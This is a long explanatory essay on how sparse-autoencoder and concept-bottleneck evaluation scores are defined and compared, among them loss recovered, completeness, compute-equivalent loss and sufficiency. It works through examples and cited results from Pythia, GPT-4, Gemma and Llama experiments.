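Scores with similar names can also have different formulas. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, from February 2026, reports a patched loss score called CE_rec:

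CE_rec = 2 − (spliced loss / original loss)

This score is 1 if the loss doesn't change and 0 if it doubles. In the illustration with an original loss of 2 nats and a spliced loss of 3, it is 0.5, compared with 0.91 for loss recovered with the zero baseline. A worse model can get a higher score for the same increase in loss. If the original loss were 4 nats, an increase of 1 nat would give 0.75. According to the log, its values shouldn't be compared with those in other papers, and the similarly named ce_loss_score in SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, uses the zero baseline.

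The log also shows that the floor for explained variance can differ between models. It compares autoencoders with eight active latents on middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The squared error per token was 43.7 in the smaller model and 161.3 in the larger one, while the error from always predicting the mean was 226.7 and 4,131.1, respectively. Explained variance was therefore higher in the larger model (96% versus 81%), although its absolute error was nearly four times as large.

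CE_rec was 0.24 for the larger model and 0.34 for the smaller one, but this is weak evidence that the larger model's autoencoder was worse. The confidence intervals overlap, and each autoencoder was trained on only 10 million tokens. In a test with 32 active latents, the larger model scored slightly better after training on ten times as much text.

"Fraction of variance unexplained" has more than one definition. It can mean the average error divided by the average squared distance from the mean, or the average of the ratios computed separately for each token. According to a forum post by StefanHex, an interpretability researcher, SAELens and SAEBench both used the second formula when the post was written.

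Suppose one token has a squared error of 10 and a squared distance from the mean of 100, while another has a squared error of 0.5 and a squared distance of 1. The first formula gives 10.5/101, or about 0.10, and the second gives the average of 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.30. The second formula gives more weight to tokens close to the mean, and its result can become very large if a token is almost at the mean.

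StefanHex found that the two versions were roughly proportional across a set of autoencoders, but the ratio between them varied by layer. Either version can therefore rank autoencoders at one layer, but values from different layers or papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

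## Can a completeness score be compared with a loss-recovered score?

The information completeness score and loss recovered turn out to be nearly the same formula. Havasi and colleagues estimate information completeness as

C ≈ (H(y) − CE(concepts)) / (H(y) − CE(full))

where H(y) is the label entropy, CE(concepts) is the cross-entropy with the side channel switched off, and CE(full) is the cross-entropy with it on. Switching the side channel off raises the loss by CE(concepts) − CE(full), and the numerator is the denominator minus this increase. Therefore

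C ≈ 1 − (CE(concepts) − CE(full)) / (H(y) − CE(full))

This is the formula that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use for loss recovered, with the label entropy in place of the loss after zeroing the activation. In the earlier example with 200 bird species, the losses were 1.5 and 0.5 nats and the label entropy was 5.3 nats, so both ways of writing the formula give 0.79.

For a language model, the closest equivalent of the label entropy is the loss of the word-frequency predictor described earlier. Using that loss instead of the usual zero baseline makes loss recovered an estimate of how much of the model's information about the next token remains after the splice.

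The two floors are nearly equal at some sites. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses loss recovered with the zero baseline for image classifiers. If the activation comes from the last layer before a linear classifier, setting it to zero leaves only the classifier's constant terms. When these are small, every class gets about the same probability, so with 200 equally common species the loss is about ln 200, or 5.3 nats, which is also the label entropy.

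Even with the same floor, loss recovered may understate how much information a reconstruction contains. A predictor's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that its input leaves about the answer, but it can be much higher if the predictor uses the input badly. Havasi and colleagues train a network to estimate the side channel from the concepts, whereas the later layers of a language model were not trained on reconstructions and may fail to use information that the reconstructions contain.

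### Compared with the truth or with the model?

The table sorts the measures by whether they compare the explanation's predictions with the true answers or with the model's own predictions, and by whether they count only the top answer or take account of the probabilities.

| | Top answer only | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Completeness score; concept-only accuracy gap | Information completeness score; loss gap; loss recovered |
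| Model's own output | Sidechannel Independence Score | KL divergence |

The score depends on the choice of reference whenever an explanation corrects the model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of photographs of 200 species. A version that uses only concepts gives the same answers, except that it corrects half of the mistakes. Its accuracy is 90%, so its completeness is (90 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 1.13. But it agrees with the original classifier on only 90% of the photographs, so a score based on agreement is 0.90.

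The Sidechannel Independence Score and KL divergence both compare a model with itself, but the score depends on whether the top answer changes, while KL divergence depends on how much the probabilities change. If switching off the side channel moves the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the top answer changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If it moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.51, the top answer stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.62 nats. Debot and Marra use the score, but the training penalty they propose can be a symmetric version of KL divergence.

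A measure of this kind also exists for autoencoders. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) splice autoencoder reconstructions into language models that classify texts and report the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same. They call this share recovery accuracy and use it to measure completeness. Like the Sidechannel Independence Score, it does not correct for chance agreement. They also say that Yeh and colleagues' score measures how well concepts recover the model's predictions, although its formula measures accuracy against the true labels.

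### Differences that change the number

Yeh and colleagues train the function g that turns concept scores back into an activation vector, while splicing uses the autoencoder's output as it is. Suppose a layer represents "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and the later layers depend only on the sign. An autoencoder that adds 2 to every value outputs 3 and 1, so the frozen layers always produce "yes". If half the right answers are "no", the spliced model does no better than chance and scores 0. Training would make g subtract the 2, and the score would be 1. Deshpande's results show that this difference matters in practice, since his training objective helped refitted readouts but lowered the frozen model's accuracy at completing sentences with the right name.

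Completeness also tests one label per input, while loss recovered averages over every token in a text. Suppose a language model reads a 500-token film review and then writes "positive" or "negative", always correctly and with certainty. An autoencoder preserves everything except the information needed for that last word, so the spliced model gives the two words equal probability. The autoencoder's completeness for the label is 0. The loss on the last word rises by 0.69 nats, but the average over the text rises by only 0.0014. If zeroing the activation raises the average loss by 10 nats, loss recovered is above 99.9%.

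The choice of label can change which of two autoencoders looks better. Deshpande fitted readouts for 4,096 random targets on each group of held-out tokens in GPT-2 small. The autoencoder trained to preserve readouts did clearly better on 67–69% of these targets, while the ordinary one did clearly better on 9–10%. Real labels aren't random targets, but a good average over many readouts evidently doesn't guarantee a good result on a particular one.

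Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a prediction is, so the accuracy-based score in the earlier fever example was 1 while the information completeness score was 0.54.

A loss-based score that is zero when the loss equals the label entropy can be negative if the explanation makes the model overconfident. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and the full model is always right with certainty. The concept version is right 80% of the time but always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.999. Its completeness is 0.6, but its loss is 1.38 nats, twice the label entropy, so its loss-based score is about −1. Making the predictions less confident could fix most of this without adding any information to the concepts.

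Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders get their concepts differently. Most bottleneck models use a list fixed in advance, but Yeh and colleagues train concept directions to predict the labels. Autoencoders learn latents that reconstruct activations, usually without any labels. Suppose a direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance but determines the label. An autoencoder with few active latents may leave it out, because including it hardly reduces the reconstruction error. Concepts trained on the label would probably include it, so completeness could be near 0 for the autoencoder's latents and near 1 for the trained concepts.

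Finally, a bottleneck model has its concepts built in, while an autoencoder explains a model that already exists. A bottleneck model without a side channel computes its label from the concept scores alone, so splicing those scores back in changes nothing. If you treat the bottleneck model as the original, its loss recovered is 100%, however inaccurate it is. Marcou and colleagues tested a hard bottleneck with 22 bird attributes that would score 100% this way, although it was right only 47.87% of the time. With the accuracy of their black-box model as the ceiling, the same bottleneck scored 0.74.

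Variance explained doesn't refer to any task, so it has no counterpart in the concept-only accuracy gap. One can compute it without labels and without running the model's later layers. Le Bail and colleagues therefore don't measure completeness by reconstruction error, since the later layers may discard some directions that don't matter for the classification.

One could still compute the fraction of variance unexplained for a set of concepts by comparing Yeh and colleagues' rebuilt activation vectors with the originals. But they train g to get the label right, which doesn't require it to reproduce the rest of the activation vector. Suppose the concepts always identify the class, g outputs the average activation vector for that class, and the frozen layers classify every average correctly. Every prediction is then correct, so completeness is at least 1. If 70% of the variance is between examples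 of the same class, the fraction of variance unexplained is 0.7.

### Computing completeness for an autoencoder

To put an autoencoder on the completeness scale, one needs a task with labels:

1. Measure the original model's accuracy on the task and choose a floor, such as the accuracy of always giving the most common label.
2. Run each input up to the chosen site and compute the autoencoder's latents.
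3. Turn the latents back into an activation vector, either with the autoencoder's own decoder or with a newly trained g.
4. Run the frozen later layers on that vector, measure the accuracy, and rescale it with the floor and the original accuracy.

A single splice can give very different scores. Suppose a language model classifies film reviews with 90% accuracy and a loss of 0.25 nats on the answer. With the autoencoder's reconstruction spliced in, the accuracy is 87% and the loss is 0.35 nats. Zeroing the activation raises the loss to 8 nats, because the model starts writing words that aren't valid answers. With two equally common labels, the scores are:

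- Completeness: (87 − 50) / (90 − 50) ≈ 0.93
- Loss recovered with the zero baseline: 1 − 0.10 / 7.75 ≈ 0.99
- Loss recovered with the label entropy as the floor: 1 − 0.10 / 0.44 ≈ 0.77

All three scores describe the same intervention on the same model, so scores are comparable only if they use the same floor and unit of performance as well as the same task.

The choice of decoder also affects what a score measures. Using the autoencoder's own decoder tests whether the original model can use the reconstruction, while training g tests whether some function of the latents could produce activations the model can use. Training a classifier to predict labels directly from the latents is simpler, but it leaves out the later layers and measures only what information the latents contain.

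With a trained map, the number of latents needs to be limited because a linear classifier can do well with meaningless concepts if it has enough of them, as the earlier bottlenecks built on random strings showed. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which about half as many concepts as the activation vector has dimensions were enough to match a black box. An autoencoder's dictionary is usually larger than the activation vector, so a high completeness score from all the latents may be little evidence of what they represent. It would help to fix the number of latents and compare the score with one from randomly chosen directions.

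Limiting the number of latents can also change which autoencoder scores higher. Deshpande compared two autoencoders on Pythia-160M, an ordinary one and one trained to preserve readouts, using classifiers limited to five latents each. The classifiers' average AUC over 60 concept families was about 0.004 lower with the readout-trained autoencoder. The difference is small and comes from a single pair, but the readout objective evidently didn't concentrate these concepts into a few latents.

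Le Bail and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two traditions. They apply the same measure to autoencoders and to ConceptSHAP, their name for Yeh and colleagues' method of finding concepts. Each method had to find 20 concepts in the same language models, which classified news articles, film reviews and tweets. They intervened on only one vector per text, near the end of the model. The table shows recovery accuracy in percent, averaged over four datasets. ClassifSAE is their own autoencoder. They train it together with a classifier that predicts the language model's answers, and they penalise latents that are active on too many texts.

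| Model | ConceptSHAP | Ordinary TopK autoencoder | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110M) | 96.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (304M) | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Pythia (410M) | 96.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Pythia (1B) | 94.1 | 98.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 96.1 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 93.5 | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| Llama-Instruct (8B) | 89.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 |

ConceptSHAP did better than the ordinary autoencoder on four of the seven models and worse on three, and the gap was never much more than four percentage points, so neither approach was consistently more complete. Training with a classifier helped most on the largest models. On Llama, ClassifSAE preserved 7.5 percentage points more of the model's answers than the ordinary autoencoder did. This is consistent with reconstruction alone sometimes missing information that matters for the label, but the comparison can't separate the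 effect of the classifier from that of the penalty.

These percentages look higher than they would on Yeh and colleagues' scale, which corrects for chance agreement. With two equally common labels, for example, a recovery accuracy of 90% would be 0.8 on that scale.

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) runs a similar test on images. It replaces activations inside CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with reconstructions that use only the 1, 5, 10 or 50 most frequently active latents for each class. It measures classification accuracy on 11 datasets and compares it with the accuracy from the original activations and from all 49,152 latents. These accuracies are enough to compute a completeness score. But if the true class of a test image decides which latents are kept, the choice reveals information about that class, and the score will be too high.

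### Bottleneck models built on autoencoders

De Santis and colleagues use both kinds of score in one project. They train an autoencoder on the features of an image classifier, then remove rarely active latents as long as this lowers loss recovered by no more than about one percentage point. GPT-4.1 names the remaining latents and labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept. The researchers then train a new layer to predict these concepts from the classifier's features, and a linear layer to predict the class from the predicted concepts.

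They build the bottleneck from predicted concepts rather than the latents themselves, because a latent's name is only a guess about what it represents. They can use loss recovered to decide which latents are safe to drop, but the final accuracy also reflects any mistakes in naming, labelling and predicting the concepts. Even if the latents recovered 99% of the loss, the finished bottleneck could lose a much larger share of the accuracy.

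The table gives accuracy in percent when an average of five concepts account for at least 95% of the evidence for or against a class. DN-CBM is the CLIP-based model from *Discover-then-Name*. The skin lesion figures are averages over the seven classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The last row applies Yeh and colleagues' rescaling to De Santis and colleagues' model, with a floor of one divided by the number of classes.

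| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.67 | 75.37 | 76.15 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.70 | 70.14 | 72.18 |
| DN-CBM | 48.12 | 42.47 | 60.23 |
| De Santis and colleagues, rescaled | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The rescaled scores are high, but leakage may account for part of them. On the bird dataset, random words worked about as well as the real concepts when predictions used ten or more concepts, though the real concepts did better with three to five. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that models trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance.

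The DN-CBM row shouldn't be rescaled with the same black box, because DN-CBM is built on a different image network. Its low accuracy on birds may reflect weaker features, a poor choice of concepts or the limit on how many concepts it can use. That limit matters, because its average accuracy rises to 66.19% when the comparison includes settings with up to 30 concepts.

Two other designs combine the approaches. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains an autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, then has a multimodal language model describe what the highest-scoring images for each latent have in common. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps some of an autoencoder's latents and adds user-requested concepts that those latents don't cover. Training the added concepts to restore the reconstruction quality lost by pruning the other latents doesn't guarantee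 that they predict any particular label, so one would have to measure that separately.

### Computing loss recovered for a bottleneck model

For a side-channel model, one can measure the loss on the same inputs with the side channel intact and with it replaced by its average over the training data. The increase in loss is the gap from using only the concepts. Converting this gap to a loss-recovered score also requires a baseline loss, such as the label entropy or the loss with both the concepts and the side channel set to their averages.

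For example, suppose the normal loss on 200 equally common species is 0.5 nats, and replacing the side channel with its average raises it to 1.7. If the floor is the label entropy of 5.3 nats, loss recovered is 1 − 1.2 / 4.8, or 0.75. If the floor is instead the loss with everything set to its average, say 6.5 nats, loss recovered is 1 − 1.2 / 6.0, or 0.80. One could also replace the concepts with their averages and leave the side channel on. If neither replacement raises the loss much, the side channel contains much the same information as the concepts.

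The average can itself be an unusual input. Suppose a side channel is 0 or 1 equally often and determines the label. The label predictor answers "yes" with certainty whenever the value is at least 0.5. Replacing the value with its average of 0.5 makes the model certain of "yes" even when the label is "no", so its loss is infinite. Debot and Marra avoid this by averaging the predictions over the possible side-channel values. In this example, each answer then has a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69 nats.

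Havasi and colleagues' replacement also depends on the concepts. If birds with long beaks usually have a certain side-channel value, this replacement keeps that relationship, while a single average for all birds removes it. The average will therefore usually give a higher loss and a lower score, even though the named concepts are the same.

If a bottleneck model has no side channel to switch off, the only option is to compare its loss with that of a separate black-box model. The result is on the same scale, but it has the same drawbacks as an accuracy gap between two separately trained networks.

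### Completeness in attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing reports a different kind of completeness score. It uses attribution graphs, each of which traces how a language model arrives at its output for one prompt. A graph includes features, which are learned units similar to an autoencoder's latents, and error terms, which stand for the part of the activations that the features fail to reconstruct. The completeness and replacement scores both measure how much of the influence on the output comes through features rather than error terms.

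The completeness score is the share of direct input to each part of the graph that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over the parts and weighted by how much each affects the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt rather than to an error term. Suppose there are three steps between the prompt and the output, and error terms contribute 10% of the influence at each step. The completeness score is then 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

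Neither score involves removing the error terms and measuring how accuracy or loss changes. A graph with a completeness of 0.9 could therefore give a different answer without its error terms, if the missing 10% determined which token the model chose.

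## How can a small loss gap hide a large loss of capability?

In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, about five sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activation, but the spliced model's loss was about what you would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

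The 10% figure is the compute-equivalent loss, the share of the original model's training compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the spliced one. Both percentages describe the same loss gap, but they differ widely because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by many nats, while the last tenth of a nat of improvement can take most of a model's training compute.

### What a tenth of a nat costs

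As training compute increases, a language model's loss falls along a fairly predictable curve, known as a scaling law. A simple version is

loss = E + R · c^(−0.05)

where c is the compute as a share of the original model's. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable, and R is the original model's reducible loss, which more training could still lower.

Suppose R is 1 nat. With a tenth of the compute, the reducible loss is 10^0.05, or about 1.12 nats, so the loss is 0.12 nats higher. If zeroing the activation raises the loss by 11 nats, an autoencoder with a loss gap of 0.12 nats scores 98.9%.

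Under this law, a given loss gap corresponds to a compute share of (1 + gap/R)^(−20). The table uses the same invented numbers.

| Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 38% |
| 0.12 | 98.9% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 98.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.50 | 95.5% | 0.03% |

These numbers aren't fitted to GPT-4, for which 98.2% corresponded to 10% of the compute instead of 2.6%. But they show why the difference between two autoencoders that score 98% and 99.5% may be much larger than it looks.

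The same loss gap also represents a larger loss of compute in a better model. A gap of 0.1 nats leaves the model with the loss of one trained with 38% of the compute if R is 2 nats, but only 15% if R is 1 nat. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports loss gaps for crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn from several checkpoints of a model at once. The gaps were smaller for checkpoints from early in training, which the paper attributes to their high original loss. A small gap may therefore only mean that the model had learned little.

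At a compute-equivalent loss of 10%, the spliced GPT-4 has the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, but it may have different abilities. The smaller model is probably somewhat worse than GPT-4 at most things, while the spliced model may have lost a few abilities completely and kept the rest.

### Later compute-equivalent figures

Few papers report a compute-equivalent loss. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for a language model with 67 million parameters. They split the model's weight matrices, instead of its activations, into simple pieces. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use matter for a given token.

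They then run the model with some of the pieces switched off or turned down, and find the point in its original training run when it had the same loss. The last column of the table adds a loss-recovered score, with a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens (10.83 nats) as the floor.

| Pieces kept | Loss (nats) | Compute-equivalent loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
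| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Less important pieces turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

Bushnaq and colleagues think that 8% to 27% compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced the whole model while Gao and colleagues replaced one layer. But they caution that the comparison assumes both models used training compute about equally efficiently. If a small model trains for a very long time, its loss barely changes towards the end, so even a tiny loss gap corresponds to a large share of the compute.

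A low compute-equivalent loss can also correspond to a very low loss-recovered score. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The researchers replaced the activations of the transcoder's latents with values that a language model predicted from written descriptions of those latents. With every latent replaced, the loss matched that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero gave a similar loss, so loss recovered would be close to 0. For GPT-4, about the same compute-equivalent loss corresponded to a score of 98.2%.

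The scores differ because zeroing one MLP raises the loss far less than zeroing the residual stream. The compute-equivalent loss therefore measures how good the spliced model is, but not how much of its performance is due to the reconstruction.

The losses that Delisle and Tan published for the Pythia models also allow a rough estimate of the lost capability. Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.967 nats, which rose to 3.205 with an autoencoder spliced in after the middle layer. Pythia-1.4B, without an autoencoder, had a loss of 3.190. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so a single autoencoder made the larger model slightly worse than one trained with roughly a fifth of the compute. Measured against a uniform guess, the autoencoder's loss recovered would still be about 97%. Bypassing the dominant direction, as Delisle and Tan propose, lowered the loss to 3.180, just below the smaller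 model's. Their autoencoders were trained on little data, so better-trained ones would probably raise the loss less.

Arthur Conmy raised two objections to compute-equivalents in the 2024 forum discussion about the zero baseline. They take a lot of resources to estimate, because you need to know how both the autoencoder and smaller language models perform. He also thought they didn't transfer well between sites, since splicing an autoencoder into an attention layer has little effect on the loss, while splicing one into the residual stream has the most.

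Leo Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. He added that every measure based on reconstruction has trouble with different sites, because the information at some sites matters more than at others. Conmy then withdrew his point about transfer, since one could rescale the compute-equivalent for each site. Such rescaling would help with the transcoder result, for example. The compute required remains a problem for models without smaller relatives or saved checkpoints, although the Pythia estimate needed only published losses.

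### A few bad tokens

The loss gap is an average over tokens. If a splice leaves 99% of tokens unchanged and raises the loss on the other 1% by 3 nats, the gap is only 0.03 nats. With an 11-nat range, loss recovered is 99.7%. But a 3-nat rise divides the probability of the correct token by about 20, for example from 0.9 to 0.045. If those tokens are the results of calculations, the model has lost most of its ability to do arithmetic.

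The compute-equivalent loss doesn't reveal this either. Under the illustrative scaling law, a gap of 0.03 nats corresponds to 55% of the compute whether the model has lost much of one capability or become slightly worse at everything.

Gains on some tokens can also hide losses on others. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tuned language models to work better with an autoencoder spliced in. The average loss fell, but the loss on 37% of tokens rose. Most changes in either direction were between 0.01 and 1 nat.

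The loss also doesn't capture how a mistake affects the text a model generates after it. When researchers measure the loss, the model predicts every token from the correct preceding text, so a wrong prediction doesn't change what it reads next. When the model writes an answer, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and all of them have to be right. The original model gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%, and the spliced model gives it 99%. The loss gap is only 0.009 nats per token, but the chance of writing the whole answer correctly falls from 61% to 0.7%. This example is more realistic for computer programs and long calculations, where one wrong symbol can spoil the result, than for ordinary prose, where many wordings are acceptable and a model can sometimes correct itself.

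### Text that the test leaves out

A loss-recovered score also depends on the text used for the test. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3 models and evaluated them on 1 billion tokens from the same distribution as the training data. This tests whether the autoencoders work on new examples of familiar text, but not whether they work on kinds of text that are rare or absent in that data.

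Short passages can also hide lost abilities. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages in all their experiments. An ability that depends on a detail hundreds of tokens earlier, such as following an instruction at the start of a long document, can't affect the loss on passages this short.

The 2024 forum post *domain specific saes* gives some evidence that the training text matters. It compares several ways of building an autoencoder for a particular subject area. Training on text from that area, or fine-tuning a general autoencoder on it, best recovered the model's performance there. Chen and colleagues cite a related finding that autoencoders trained on chat data had a latent for refusing requests, while those trained on the Pile, a general text collection, did not. A test on the Pile would probably not reveal the missing latent, because a model rarely needs to refuse anything when it predicts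 ordinary documents.

### Several autoencoders at once

Most published scores are for a single spliced autoencoder, but tracing a computation through a model may require autoencoders at several layers. Chen and colleagues spliced up to 15 into Llama-3.1-8B at once. The table shows the loss in nats before and after they fine-tuned the model to work with the autoencoders.

| Autoencoders spliced in | Loss | Loss after fine-tuning |
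|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With five autoencoders, the model did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. With 15, it was not much better than a uniform guess over Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would have a loss of about 11.8 nats. The loss was higher with five autoencoders than with seven, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number of autoencoders.

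Errors build up partly because only the first autoencoder receives the model's normal activations, while later ones receive activations that earlier ones have changed. *ReSAE* (2026) tests this with four layers of Pythia-1.4B. In the easier version of the test, each autoencoder reconstructs the activation from the untouched model. The ReSAE autoencoders had the lowest loss at every sparsity level in this version, but their best was still 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the original model. In the harder version, the later autoencoders receive the altered activations, and ordinary autoencoders did better than ReSAE ones when very few latents were active.

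Testing every combination of layers isn't practical either. If each of 32 layers can be original or replaced, there are 2^32 possible models, or more than 4 billion. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) addresses this with a training penalty that compares outputs when activations pass from the original model into the replacement layers, or the other way round. This should make partly replaced models more reliable, but it covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

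### Benchmark scores with an autoencoder spliced in

Chen and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on Gemma-2 models with and without an autoencoder. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both have four options per question. The table gives accuracy in percent. The rescaled columns apply Yeh and colleagues' completeness formula, with the 25% expected from guessing as the floor and the original model's accuracy as the ceiling.

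| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | Rescaled | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 0.79 | 55.0 | 50.9 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 0.87 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 0.97 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 0.89 |

On MMLU, the smallest model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, while the largest lost hardly any. But on HellaSwag, the largest model lost about a tenth of its advantage, so a good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Chen and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Most scores fell there too, but many of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

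All three benchmarks may understate the damage to long answers. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the model only chooses between given options, so mistakes can't build up over a long answer. The MMLU average also combines many subjects, so it could hide a much larger drop in one of them.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) report a far larger drop. They studied LLaVA-Next, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They trained autoencoders at five of its layers, using 1.2 million captioned images. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 latents, with an average of only five active per token.

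On captions held back from training, loss recovered was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. The researchers then tested the spliced model on three sets of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced activations only at the image tokens, but when they did so at all tokens, it dropped to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

Rajaram and colleagues think the likely cause is the difference between the training text, which was mostly captions with simple instructions, and the more complex multiple-choice questions. That is plausible, but five active latents per token may also be too few to represent a complicated question, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In either case, the score on captions didn't predict the model's failure on the questions.

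The good result at the image tokens is also weaker evidence than it seems. In another experiment, the researchers found that setting the residual stream to zero at every image token had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions after layer 12, probably because information about the image had already moved to the text tokens. Three of the five autoencoders were at later layers, where even a poor reconstruction of the image tokens might do little harm.

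### Testing one ability at a time

Researchers can also test a single ability. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, in which the model should complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. This is the task on which Deshpande's autoencoders did worse despite a better average KL.

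They measure the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus the log-probability of the wrong one. In the original model it averages about 3.3, so the right name is about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. They then splice reconstructions into groups of attention heads that do a particular job in this task, such as detecting the repeated name, and compute

sufficiency = average logit difference after splicing / average logit difference before splicing

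A score of 1 means that, on average, the model's output favors the right name as strongly as before. A score of 0 means that it favors neither name. The baseline is therefore failure at this task, which is much stricter than a baseline of setting the model's activations to zero.

If sufficiency is 0.5, the right name is only about five times as likely as the wrong one. The model may still choose correctly on almost every sentence, so accuracy might hardly change. If you count only the two names, the loss on that token rises by about 0.14 nats, which adds 0.00014 nats to the average over a 1,000-token text. The sufficiency score detects damage that both accuracy and average loss could miss.

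Sufficiency is also an average, so a few sentences with very large logit differences could dominate it. Makelov and colleagues point this out, but found that most of the differences were close to the mean.

They also built a second dictionary from their knowledge of the task, to learn what a good reconstruction of these activations would look like. It has a vector for each possible value of three facts: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for "the right name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the overall average. To reconstruct the activations for a sentence, they add the three vectors that apply to it to the overall average. If this dictionary preserves the ability and an autoencoder doesn't, the autoencoder has missed something that a few directions can describe.

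A second test measures what the reconstruction leaves out. The researchers replace each activation with the average activation plus the autoencoder's error. If the model can still do the task, the error must contain information that the task needs. The score is

necessity = 1 − |D(error) − D(mean)| / |D(original) − D(mean)|

where D is the average logit difference with the activation replaced by the mean plus the error, replaced by the mean alone, or left as it was. For example, if the three values are 0.9, 0.3 and 3.3, necessity is 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8. The error then restores a fifth of what the mean removes.

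Makelov and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on sentences from the task and others trained on ordinary web text. Both kinds had interpretable latents for the task. Some of the autoencoders trained on task sentences let the researchers edit facts such as the name about as effectively as their own dictionary did. This is encouraging, but those autoencoders only had to represent one narrow kind of sentence. The method also takes a lot of work for each new ability, because researchers must first find out which facts the model uses.

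### Can fine-tuning close the gap?

A spliced model may do badly because the reconstruction has lost information, or because the later layers can't use the information in its new form. Chen and colleagues tried to fix the second problem with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two narrow, trainable matrices, A and B, so that Wx becomes Wx + ABx. In this study, the trainable matrices had at most about 3% as many parameters as the model.

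The researchers also froze the autoencoder and trained A and B on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's. With Gemma Scope autoencoders, this closed 30–55% of the loss gap, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Adapting only the first layer after the splice achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, so much of the problem may be a fairly simple mismatch between the reconstruction and what the next layer can use.

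In these tests, the researchers fine-tuned only the layers after the autoencoder, so the model couldn't recover any information that the reconstructions had lost. Some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming less confident where information was missing, rather than from using the reconstructions better. Lower confidence in those places reduces the loss without restoring any ability.

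The benchmark results suggest that much of the damage remains after fine-tuning. On MMLU, fine-tuning regained 1.6 of the 5.1 points that Gemma-2-2B had lost, 1.5 of 5.8 for the 9B model and 0.4 of 1.2 for the 27B model. On HellaSwag, it regained between 29% and 45% of the lost points.

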